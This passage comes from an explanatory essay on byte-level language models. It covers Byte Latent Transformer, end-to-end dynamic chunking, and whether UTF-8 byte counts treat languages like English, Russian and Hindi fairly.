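If a fixed tokenizer introduces unwanted preferences, the model can instead read bytes and group them into larger units itself. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru et al., 2024) starts a new unit where the next byte is hard to predict, so less predictable parts of a text get more computation. In experiments with up to 8 billion parameters, its models performed as well as models with ordinary tokenizers.

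Starting a new unit where the next byte is hard to predict removes the fixed vocabulary, but other outside influences remain. As *SOMBRERO* (2026) notes, a separately trained byte model measures that difficulty, so the units depend on that model's training data. Developers also choose how uncertain the prediction must be before a new unit starts. As with log-loss, the bytes that are hard to predict may not be the ones that matter to a reader.

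*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) trains a byte-level model end to end, including the part that splits the input into chunks. With the same data and computation, the model did better than a strong transformer that used BPE. The advantage was larger for Chinese, computer code and DNA, where the usual splitting rules work less well, and on DNA the model was nearly four times as data-efficient. The network learns to place boundaries where they help lower the loss, so the boundaries depend on the training data and on what the loss measures.

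Networks may form such units even when they aren't designed to. When Wang and colleagues asked a byte model to copy text without spaces, its middle layers repeatedly drew information from a few positions, often near the ends of words. The researchers then made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages over spans of about four bytes. This hardly changed the model's performance on later tasks, but the same change made a model that read ordinary tokens perform considerably worse.

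This helps the defender, because nobody gave the byte model a list of words. But processing text as bytes takes more compute. The token models predicted text better than the byte models when both used the same amount of compute, but worse when both had the same number of parameters. Running the token models through their layers four times closed most of the gap at equal parameters, so much of the advantage of bytes seems to come from extra computation.

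### Whether bytes are neutral

The number of bytes a character takes depends on a standard that people designed. In UTF-8, the usual standard for text, a basic English letter takes one byte and a letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three. Weighting every byte equally therefore doesn't give equal content equal weight.

Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models for several languages and looked for the best average number of bytes per unit. They also doubled the length of English text by inserting bytes that added no information.

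| Text | Bytes for the same content, relative to English | Lowest loss per byte | Best number of bytes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 0.960 bits | 3.71 |
| English with dummy bytes | 2.0 | 0.492 bits | 6.97 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 0.461 bits | 5.67 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 0.337 bits | 8.09 |

The dummy bytes roughly halved the loss per byte and nearly doubled the best unit size, although the text was the same. Multiplying the loss per byte by the relative length gives four fairly similar results, between 0.88 and 0.98. This is good evidence for the defender that total log-loss depends much less on the encoding than per-byte averages do. But a training run that gives each language the same number of bytes would still include less than half as much Hindi content as English.

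Changing the encoding can reduce this disparity. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) proposes switching some scripts to the UTF-16 standard, which would shorten many characters from three bytes to two. But an English letter and a Chinese character don't carry the same amount of information, so someone has to decide whether to equalise characters, words or translated sentences. Even an encoding that treated all scripts alike would start from writing, which preserves a speaker's words but little of the voice.
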